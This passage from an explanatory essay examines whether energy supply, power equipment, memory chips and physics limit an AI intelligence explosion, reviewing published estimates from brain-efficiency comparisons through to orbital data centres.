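The choice of computer matters more. At 1,460 trillion FLOP/s and 270 kilowatts, the simulation ran at about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. Current AI chips reach about 10¹³, nearly 2,000 times as many, but they do so using 4-bit numbers, which may be too imprecise for simulating cells. If the simulation could run on such chips, the corrected power estimate for one brain would fall to about 130 gigawatts, a ninth of American generating capacity.

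Nearly all of the total comes from the claim, expressed as f, that computers are trillions of times less efficient than brains. The number of brains contributes much less. All 8 billion human brains together run on about 100 gigawatts, so a machine as efficient as a brain could do three times as much thinking as humanity on about 300 gigawatts.

Stiefel and Coggan's earlier preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, made the stronger claim that the energy use of present semiconductor technology "will prevent" a superintelligence. The published version drops the "hard" limit from its title and calls energy "a significant if not insurmountable barrier". Both versions limit the claim to current computer architectures and suggest imitating biology as a way out. The claim is therefore about present technology, even though the paper appeals to the thermodynamics of computation.

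### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar argument eight years earlier, in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), about half of what humanity uses. Since a brain runs on about 10 watts, computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling. He thought 40 doublings very unlikely without a basic change in how computers work.

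Krauss did not explain how he arrived at the figure of 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, tried to reconstruct it. The average computer of the time, including many old ones, used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for a brain. Sandberg also cited evidence that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years rather than every three, which would shorten the wait from 120 years to 63.

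Krauss's figure is now out of date because hardware has become more efficient. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second take 40 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized data centre uses. By this comparison, more than five of Krauss's twelve orders of magnitude have gone in about a decade, though it overstates the improvement because modern chips' operations use shorter numbers.

Sandberg's broader objection was that assuming some number of operations per second for a brain and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". In an earlier post he had used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, to be on the safe side. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a single mind would then need between one gigawatt and one terawatt.

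### The price of thinking at the Landauer limit

A third argument is about money. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (2021), a user called hippke on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued roughly as follows:

1. Reversible computing is impractical, so the Landauer limit sets a lowest price for computation, about one euro for 10²² FLOP.
2. Intelligence rises more slowly than the computation behind it, because dividing up work is never perfect and faster chips use disproportionately more power.
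3. Algorithms cannot improve for ever.
4. So each further gain in intelligence will cost more, until training larger models stops being worthwhile.
5. So progress will probably break down before a singularity.

The price in the first step is not really a physical limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it corresponds to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, only 30 times better than present chips. The Landauer limit would give a ceiling that low only if each FLOP erased about 1.2 million bits. In an earlier post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, the same user based this number on how many transistors chips then switched per operation, and acknowledged that designers could reduce it. A commenter on that post thought a million erasures per operation was "a bit excessive". Ho and colleagues estimated that an efficient chip would need 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation.

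Even at Hippke's price, thinking would be cheap. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one euro would buy nearly four months of thought. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would still buy more than a day. Training would eventually get expensive, but 10 billion euros would cover 10³² FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that budget would cover about 300,000 times as much computation.

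The main rebuttal in the comments, that growth may stop only after a singularity, also applies to Baird's argument. Ten doublings past human ability would still count as a singularity for anyone living through them. The same commenter added that a machine could be 10,000 times less efficient than a brain and still have an electricity bill below the minimum wage in many countries. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, such a machine would cost $12 an hour to power if a brain uses 12 watts and $20 if it uses 20, so the claim holds only in rich countries or where electricity is cheap. The bill would be lower if the machine were closer to the brain in efficiency.

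Another commenter pointed out that a gifted 20-year-old's brain has used only about 3 megawatt-hours, so physics must allow that kind of intelligence to develop on that much energy. The comment priced this at $30, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it is $300. hippke replied that evolution had already done much of the work and stored the result in 700 megabytes of DNA. That is a fair point about how hard such a system is to find, but it has little bearing on the energy needed, since writing 700 megabytes at close to the Landauer limit takes only trillionths of a joule.

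By the end of the discussion, hippke was making a different claim, that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than a human can exist. That may be true, but it is unrelated to the price of electricity.

### Must AI imitate neurons?

Stiefel and Coggan's crucial premise is that a machine need not reproduce the exact structure of a brain, but "in any case the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to pulling a cart. A car is very different from an ox, but either must do the same work to move the cart a given distance.

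The comparison works for carts because physics fixes the work needed to move them. For most mental tasks, nobody knows the minimum work needed, and where one can check, brains often do far more than that. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes a few millionths of a second. The person's billions of neurons fire the whole time, but hardly any of that activity is necessary for the sorting. The computer produces the same sorted list with far less work, and falls short only if it must also reproduce everything that happened in the person's head.

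Even imitating neurons takes more or less computation depending on the level of detail. A standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one that produces similar firing patterns takes 13. Stiefel and Coggan allow for a thousandfold saving of this kind and say that it would not be enough. They also call their estimate a lower bound, because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out much of the chemistry inside cells. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since simulating every protein would take still more computation, whether or not thought depends on every protein.

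*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) accepts that energy is an obstacle to running brain emulations on current computers, but notes that other routes to superintelligence could be more efficient. Sandberg likewise expects AI designed from scratch to work differently from a brain, and treats the brain's 20 watts as proof that such efficiency is possible, not as a minimum power requirement.

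Today's AI is evidence for this view, though not conclusive. Language models write working programs and hold conversations without simulating ion channels or proteins. Stiefel and Coggan exclude such successes because they cover limited domains, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That is a reasonable standard for superintelligence. However, they also assume that two systems can be equally intelligent only if they do equally complex computation. An AI that passed every practical test with less computation would fail by definition, but that does not show that such an AI is impossible.

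Some writers suggest that the brain is already close to the best efficiency physics allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that it is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post, replies that a synapse does an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than erasing one bit. Sandberg's figures are consistent with both views, depending on how much computation the brain is assumed to do. In one simple neural model, a network loses about one bit of information per spike, which would require less than a billionth of a watt for a whole brain. But if every synapse runs the 1,200-FLOP model, Sandberg found that the brain is within about a factor of 20 of the limit, assuming each FLOP erases one bit. Even a perfectly efficient brain would not cap machine intelligence, because a machine can use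 far more than the brain's 20 watts.

### How much power a brain's worth of computation takes

Suppose that AI has to do as many operations per second as a brain, and that an operation at a synapse counts as about one FLOP. The power needed is then:

**power = operations per second ÷ FLOP per joule**

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10¹³ FLOP per joule, this gives 100 watts, or five times the 20 watts of a brain. (Published figures for the brain's power range from 10 to 20 watts.)

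Both numbers need adjusting. Estimates of the brain's computing speed based on counting signals that cross synapses are near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to Sharma, and those that add processing in the branches of each neuron and slower chemical changes reach 10¹⁷. In 1989, Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy supply to calculate a lower range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

The chip's 10¹³ FLOP per joule is a peak figure. When companies run finished models, their chips commonly do useful arithmetic only a tenth of the time. A chip that draws full power throughout then needs ten times as much energy per useful operation. Cooling and power conversion add about 30 per cent to energy use in a typical data centre.

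| Brain's computation | Chips at peak | 40% in use, with cooling | 10% in use, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1 W | 3 W | 13 W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100 W | 325 W | 1.3 kW |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 kW | 33 kW | 130 kW |

Sharma reaches nearly the same result as the last column by assuming 10¹² FLOP per joule for real workloads. On the middle estimate, a machine then uses 1.3 kilowatts, 65 times as much power as a brain. It would still be cheap to run, at about $1,100 a year if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

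Prices give a rough check on these figures. In the SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, a million tokens cost between 1 and 18 cents, depending on the hardware and speed. If that entire cost were electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each token would use 0.4 to 6.5 joules. The real figure must be lower because the cost also includes the chips. A thousand words, or about 1,300 tokens, would therefore take at most 0.5 to 8 kilojoules. A person typing 40 words a minute would take 25 minutes, and a 20-watt brain uses 30 kilojoules in that time. A model that reasons at length first might produce ten times as many tokens, raising its range to 5 to 84 kilojoules. The energy per written token could also be higher than these averages if the test counted tokens that the model only read. Still, the machine and the brain use roughly similar amounts of energy on this task, though the comparison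 doesn't account for the quality of the writing.

Training is much less efficient. Sharma estimates that a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 83 gigawatt-hours, some 24,000 times as much as a human brain uses in its first 20 years. But any number of copies of a model can share one training run, while each person has to learn separately. With a million copies, each copy's share is 83 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in six months.

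Whether power supply is a problem depends on the number of minds. On the middle estimate, a million brain-equivalents need about 1.3 gigawatts, about as much as one large data-centre site. If each needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total rises to 130 gigawatts, nearly three times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2024. Stiefel and Coggan's full requirement, three times the capacity of all human brains, would take 24 billion brain-equivalents. On present chips and the middle estimate, these would need about 31,000 gigawatts, one and a half times humanity's total energy use. Their conclusion therefore holds only if a superintelligence has to match every human brain three times over on today's hardware. A system that outthinks the world's researchers would need far less power, because there are only millions of them.

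### Sunlight and waste heat

Sunlight is the largest continuous source of energy on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the sunlight reaching the planet at 5.5 million exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) a year, of which Earth reflects about 30 per cent. The rest, about 3.8 million exajoules, is roughly 6,050 times the 633 exajoules that people use each year.

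Exponential growth would close this gap within a few centuries:

**years = ln(6,050) ÷ growth rate = 8.7 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 380**

At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use multiplies by ten every century. That rate is close to the 2.1 per cent average between 1964 and 2024. In a separate blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg estimated that it would take about 300 years to reach the total sunlight that falls on Earth. That estimate appears to be based on the faster growth of electricity, which had been doubling every 19 years.

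Energy from fusion or fission would cause problems much sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Nuclear power adds heat, so the temperature has to rise until the extra radiation balances it. Solar panels add less heat, because most of the sunlight that lands on them would have become heat anyway.

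The table applies the fourth-power rule to an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) and assumes that all the additional energy comes from nuclear sources. It leaves out climate feedbacks, such as melting ice, which would probably make the first two dates earlier.

| Milestone | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 1 °C | 85 | 190 |
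| Waste heat warms the surface by 3 °C | 260 | 240 |
| Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 6,050 | 380 |
| Surface reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 400 |

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate only the last of these temperatures and get a slightly later date. Their result implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, rather than its ground temperature.

Solar power does not avoid the problem completely, because panels are darker than most land. If a desert reflects 30 per cent of the light and a panel reflects 5 per cent, the panel adds heat equal to a quarter of the sunlight that hits it, which is more than the electricity an ordinary panel produces. Over dark ocean, the effect would be close to zero. Computers in space running on solar power collected there would not heat the Earth.

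These ceilings are far above what the early stages of an intelligence explosion would need. Warming the planet by 1 °C would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule, that much power could run 1.7 trillion brain-equivalents if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 17 billion if each needs 10¹⁷.

With faster growth, demand would reach the ceilings sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that at 15 per cent a year, a recent growth rate for data centres, demand would reach the sunlight ceiling in about 60 years. But they apply that rate to all human energy use, most of which has nothing to do with computers. At the same rate, the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024 would take nearly 100 years to grow to the level of absorbed sunlight. Nachtrieb and Smith also attribute all data-centre electricity to AI, which used only part of it.

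If AI used about 6 gigawatts at the start and its power use doubled every year, after 24 years it would need as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight. An intelligence explosion driven by power alone therefore couldn't continue at that rate on Earth for much longer, even if anyone could build the equipment so quickly.

### How much room is left in total

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. A second version of their estimates gives 12 orders of magnitude for software instead of 13, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty.

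| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Extra power needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12–13 | No |
| Better chips | 6 | No |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | 5 | Yes |
| More chips, using the Sun's entire output | 9 more | Yes |

If a software explosion has room for 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, a chip-technology explosion has room for 19, and a full-stack explosion has room for 24 on Earth or 33 in the Solar System. Only 5 of the 24 on Earth require more power. However, the estimates vary greatly in quality.

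The figure for energy on Earth combines two factors. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. The hundredfold figure is out of date, since every increase in AI's electricity use leaves less room for growth. Sharma cites a projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, and assumes that AI will account for 20 to 60 per cent of their computing. If electricity use follows the same split, AI will use the equivalent of roughly 1 or 2 per cent of today's electricity, which would use up most of one order of magnitude of the possible growth.

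The factor of 3,000 is also generous. If it applies to all the energy people now use, it means turning half of the sunlight Earth absorbs into useful power. Ordinary panels convert about a fifth of the light that hits them, so they could not do this even if they covered the oceans. The estimate is easier to defend if it applies to electricity alone, which would require about 8 per cent of absorbed sunlight.

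The 6 orders of magnitude for chips assume a replacement for CMOS, without which only about 2 remain.

A person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, assuming the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a future model called GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP to train, and that each of its computations would be as useful as one in a brain. AI training would then be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They add another 4 to 12 because human learning is also far from ideal. People spend little of their time studying, the quality of what they learn from varies, and evolution had to work with living cells. Their estimate of the total room for software improvement is therefore 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

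The first part looks too large if the best current systems are already close to human ability. With Sharma's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026, the gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The gap also depends on the brain's computing speed, the same uncertain number used in the power calculations. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, human learning takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap shrinks to half an order of magnitude.

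One reader of the estimates noticed that a supporting calculation added yearly threefold gains in algorithms instead of multiplying them, but thought the correction would not change the main results. The reader also observed that the energy figures are well grounded, because astronomers know the Sun's output, while the figures for software and chips are highly speculative.

Most of the estimated room for growth without extra power is speculative. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude depend on a judgement about how much better than a human a learner could be, and nobody has built a system that tests it. A critic who rejects that judgement, accepts the highest figure for the brain and expects no successor to CMOS would conclude that computing can grow by only about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 300, before it needs more power.

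## How fast can the supply of electricity and chips grow?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's total. AI companies are short of power stations, transformers, grid connections and memory chips, though AI is in no danger of exhausting the planet's energy. A company can build a data centre in two years or less, but may wait five years or more for the power to run it. If an intelligence explosion needs new hardware, these delays will limit its speed.

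### How much electricity AI uses

In the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) expect data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. AI-focused centres, which house large numbers of specialised AI chips, are growing fastest. Their electricity use rose by 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The table also converts each yearly total into average power. Its 2025 figure for AI-focused centres is calculated backwards from the forecast that their use will slightly more than triple.

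| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh (55 GW) | 950 TWh (108 GW) |
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh (17 GW) | 465 TWh (53 GW) |
| AI-focused share of the total | about 31% | 49% |
| All data centres' share of world electricity | over 1.5% | about 3% |

The largest data centers now have power capacities comparable to the demand of a city such as San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 second at 946. These data center estimates exclude cooling, and Epoch AI expects one in five of them to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. More power does not always mean more computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still lists Colossus 2 as the world's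 largest by computing capacity.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, their power every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and power 1.9-fold, so computation per watt rose by about a third each year. Spencer and Singh report a similar gain for leading AI chips, of 30 to 40 per cent a year. Counted in doublings, more than two-thirds of the growth in performance came from using more power. This supports the critics' claim about the recent past, but it doesn't show that progress must always work this way.

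The largest training runs grew even faster, by a factor of four to five each year, so companies must also have trained for longer, used a larger share of their machines, or got more out of each chip.

### What happens if the doubling continues

If a 946-megawatt site doubled its power use every year, after twelve years it would draw 946 × 2¹² megawatts, or about 3.9 terawatts. That is more than the world's current average electricity generation of about 3.5 terawatts.

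In *AI is going to run out of power*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, Horton (2026) makes a similar calculation for the United States. Horton starts from Epoch AI's projection that American AI data centres could grow from 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Another tenfold rise would bring them to 500 gigawatts in 2035, and they would then use more electricity than all American customers now buy.

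The 2035 figure depends heavily on the starting figure. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a worldwide total of about 30 gigawatts for late 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as the projection assumed, the starting point was 15 gigawatts. Reaching 50 gigawatts by 2030 would then take only a 3.3-fold increase, and repeating that increase would give about 170 gigawatts in 2035.

The rate of growth matters just as much:

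| Starting point | Assumed growth | Years to reach 3.5 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, 1 GW | doubles every year | 12 |
| All AI data centres, 30 GW of capacity | doubles every year | 7 |
| AI-focused centres, 17 GW in average use | 50% a year, as in 2025 | 13 |
| AI-focused centres, 17 GW in average use | triples every five years, as the IEA expects | 24 |

Growth at any of these rates has to slow within a few decades, and probably much sooner, because other users also need electricity. Chips and software can keep improving after power levels off, so AI progress need not stop at the same time. These growth rates also don't show how capable AI will be by then. Seven yearly doublings multiply power by 128. If efficiency also rises by a third each year, computation grows about 900-fold, and an entire intelligence explosion might happen within that range.

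Companies' plans imply slower growth. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. From Colossus 2 in mid-2026 to Meta's Hyperion site at the start of 2028, the planned records double about every ten months. Going from New Carlisle today to Microsoft's 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin in 2028 would mean power doubling every 16 months. But the list of planned sites includes only those where construction has begun, so projects that haven't broken ground could still make growth faster.

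### Queues for power equipment

Building new transmission lines takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's 2025 report, and waits for transformers and cables doubled in three years. For other equipment, the estimates are:

| Item | Typical wait or construction time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | about 2 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Transformer | 2–3 years on average | Spencer and Singh |
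| High-voltage transformer | 5 years or more | Horton |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years, often longer | Spencer and Singh; Horton |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places | Spencer and Singh |

Nuclear power takes even longer to add. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. Technology companies have signed agreements for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would make largely in factories. The capacity covered by these agreements grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts during 2025, but the IEA expects the first projects to start running only around 2030.

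A long wait for equipment can come from a backlog of orders rather than slow production. If a manufacturer can ship 100 turbines a year and has 500 on order, a new customer waits five years, even if each turbine takes only months to build. Doubling the factory's output would halve the wait. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers have not yet matched this jump in demand, which accounts for much of the delay.

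Equipment manufacturers have reason to be careful about expanding. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, recounts that American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but the expected demand disappeared. ABB, a leading maker of transformers, then closed plants and cut a tenth of the staff in that business. A factory built for an AI boom could also lose money if demand falls short.

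The same episode shows how quickly capacity can be built. Adding 45 gigawatts for AI by 2030 would require less than a quarter of the capacity the country built in those five years, but adding another 450 gigawatts by 2035 would require more than twice that five-year total.

Some of the power that customers are requesting today may also never be needed. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, although the state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at once. Spencer and Singh expect only a limited share of such projects to go ahead. Even so, the magazine Works in Progress reports that the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028, and that the operator of the largest American grid failed to buy enough future capacity in 2025.

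### Memory and packaging

Chip production has its own bottlenecks. In 2025, manufacturers were short of capacity for packaging, the final stage, in which they enclose a finished chip and connect it to power and cooling. By early 2026, the tightest limit was the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need in large amounts. Leading GPU systems each had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also uses three times as much silicon-wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

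Memory chip prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from nearly four months of supply to three weeks. Manufacturers are building new factories, but the shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until 2028. One of the extrapolations has the world's AI capacity doubling every year from 30 gigawatts, which would require 30 gigawatts of new capacity in the first year and 60 in the second. Unless each server needs less memory, growth that fast is impossible before 2028, even with unlimited electricity.

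Chip supply also depends on materials such as helium, which chip factories use to cool their equipment and keep it clean. No substitute works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers have since relied on stockpiles and other suppliers.

### Can money solve the power problem?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing more than anything else does. Others think companies can get enough power if they pay for it. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI agreed in a December 2025 newsletter, which asked whether "almost everyone" was wrong about America's AI power problem, and called power less of a bottleneck than people think.

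An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its chips. Spencer and Singh put this at five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear power plant, so paying for an entire nuclear plant to supply the data centre would add only 10 to 20 per cent to a company's bill. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other customer for turbines and transformers, and can afford forms of power that would be too expensive for a steel mill.

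The most popular way to get around the grid's limits is to generate power on site. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026) agree that the American grid cannot add capacity fast enough, but expect on-site power to serve at least half of new data centres each year by 2028. Kauf (*Key questions on energy and AI*, IEA slides, 2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centres.

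The IEA is more cautious. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so it must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are scarce, and building on site may not be faster. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

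Developers who use solar panels and batteries don't have to queue for turbines. If panels average a fifth of their maximum output, a one-gigawatt data centre needs five gigawatts of panels, covering at least 25 square kilometres, plus batteries for the night. Horton accepts that this could work for sites of 100 megawatts, but argues that gigawatt sites still need high-voltage transformers made to order. A developer might avoid these by splitting a large site into ten separate power networks, though each would then need its own reserves.

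Other obstacles are political, which makes them harder to solve with money than equipment delays. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the United States is technically able to produce the gas and build the plants, and that the main impediments are institutions and regulation. Local opposition is also growing. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and in 2026 New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres.

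Those who think money will solve the problem have the better case for the rest of the 2020s, because 50 gigawatts is modest for a country that has built much more than that in five years. Their case is weaker for a further tenfold rise, because AI companies would then need most of the supply, rather than a small part they could get by outbidding other customers.

### Why energy use rises while each task needs less

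The energy that AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to Spencer and Singh. Google reported a 33-fold drop per text prompt in the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. If AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1 per cent of data centres' electricity. Yet total use keeps rising:

**total energy = energy per task × number of tasks**

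AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, they must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the old kind. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users, so each user received roughly five times as much. (This is only a rough guide, because some of the electricity went into training.)

Much of the extra work comes from new kinds of tasks. Spencer and Singh estimate that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a simple text answer, while an AI agent that reasons at length and works through several steps uses about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. Agents can also keep running when nobody is waiting for a reply, so human attention no longer limits demand.

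The rebound effect is the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency. When it outweighs the saving, economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that better steam engines increased the use of coal. Suppose each 1 per cent fall in the cost of a task raises the number of tasks by ε per cent, and that cost is proportional to energy. A tenfold fall in energy per task then multiplies total energy use by 10^(ε−1), so total use falls by 37 per cent if ε is 0.8 and rises by 58 per cent if ε is 1.2.

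Rising electricity use does not prove that ε is above 1, because AI also became more capable, which attracts more users at any given price. It also doesn't prove that progress needs ever more power. If governments froze the power supply, companies would still get more computing from the same power every year and could drop their least valuable uses. But they would lose the growth that came from larger machines, which until recently was most of the total.

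### When infrastructure holds software back

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how construction could delay an intelligence explosion. The model separates what AI software could do from what existing infrastructure can run:

1. Research improves AI software at a pace that does not depend on infrastructure.
2. The computing power needed to run a system rises exponentially with its capability.
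3. The computing power that infrastructure can support grows at a fixed rate.
4. A company can use a new system only once the infrastructure can support it.

"Physical headroom", F, is the computing power available divided by the computing power required, at the moment when software alone would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). A headroom of 2 means that the infrastructure could support twice what AGI needs. Burtsev assumes for illustration that a superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25, or 28 per cent a year. The time from AGI software until the infrastructure can support a superintelligence is then:

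**years = ln(100/F) ÷ 0.25**

In the main example, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Another of the paper's scenarios has much stronger feedback and takes less than half a year. Applying the formula to both gives:

| Headroom | Delay to AGI | AGI to superintelligence, slow software | AGI to superintelligence, fast software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 11.8 years (no delay) | 10.1 years |
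| 2 | none | 15.6 years | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 years | 18.4 years |

If software improves slowly, a headroom of 2 adds 3.8 years and a headroom of 0.75 adds 6.6 years, on top of the delay to AGI. If software improves quickly, infrastructure accounts for almost all of the wait. A headroom of 100 would remove the delay in both cases. So the faster AI can improve itself, the more it matters how much computing power already exists.

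Burtsev describes these numbers as assumptions for the scenario. The growth rate of 0.25 looks low, because the IEA's forecast for AI-focused centres implies a rate of about 0.23 for electricity alone, and better chips add about 0.3. At a combined rate of 0.5, a headroom of 2 would cause no delay with slow software, but a delay of nearly eight years with fast software.

The factor of 100 matters even more, and nobody knows its true value. If better algorithms let a superintelligence run on the same machines as AGI, the factor would be 1, and any delay would come before AGI. The model's estimate of the wait after AGI therefore depends on the assumption that superintelligence needs more hardware.

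### Robots that build factories

AI might also shorten the construction times themselves. In an "industrial explosion", robots build factories that make more robots, along with chips and power plants. A full-stack intelligence explosion would depend on this. Proponents expect three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year.
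- Very small machines copy themselves, eventually doubling in days or weeks.

The yearly doubling comes from two rough calculations. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all their output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that time. The second calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and replaces six workers earning $40,000 each. It would pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories extends this to a year or more.

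Both calculations treat manufacturing output of equal value as interchangeable. A biscuit factory adds to that output but cannot make turbines or memory chips, and converting it takes time. The calculations also leave out mines, permits and shortages of raw materials. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The estimate of days or weeks is much weaker still, because it is based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

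Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow from a million to a billion. Growth would be faster if robots got cheaper to make as their numbers grew. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the same growth would take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 years, or about 5.4 years. An industrial explosion could therefore change the world within a decade, but it would add little in the first years of an intelligence explosion, because most of the robots would not yet exist.

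### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to avoid the grid by putting computers in space. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and some orbits are in sunlight almost all the time. A good desert site averages 200 to 250 watts over day and night, so a panel in such an orbit collects five to seven times as much energy. A one-gigawatt data centre there would need about 3.7 square kilometres of panels that convert 20 per cent of the light.

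A data centre in space would also have to get rid of a gigawatt of heat without air or water. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 830 watts per square metre if both sides face empty space, so the data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. A hotter radiator could be smaller. Cooling is a serious engineering problem, but the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels.

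Launch cost is a bigger obstacle. If panels, radiators and computers together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes and need 200 launches of 100 tonnes each. At $1,500 per kilogram, close to the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, the launches would cost $30 billion, more than half the price of a complete data centre on the ground. At $200 per kilogram they would cost $4 billion, similar to the lower end of costs for a gigawatt of nuclear power. Google, which announced its own orbital project in November 2025, thought launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s.

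So far, companies have launched much less computing hardware into orbit than they plan to. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

Orbital data centres would need no turbines, transmission lines or grid connections. But they would use the same processors and memory as data centres on the ground, and technicians could not easily replace failed parts. As long as the memory supply limits the world to about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, moving some of them into space would not increase the total.

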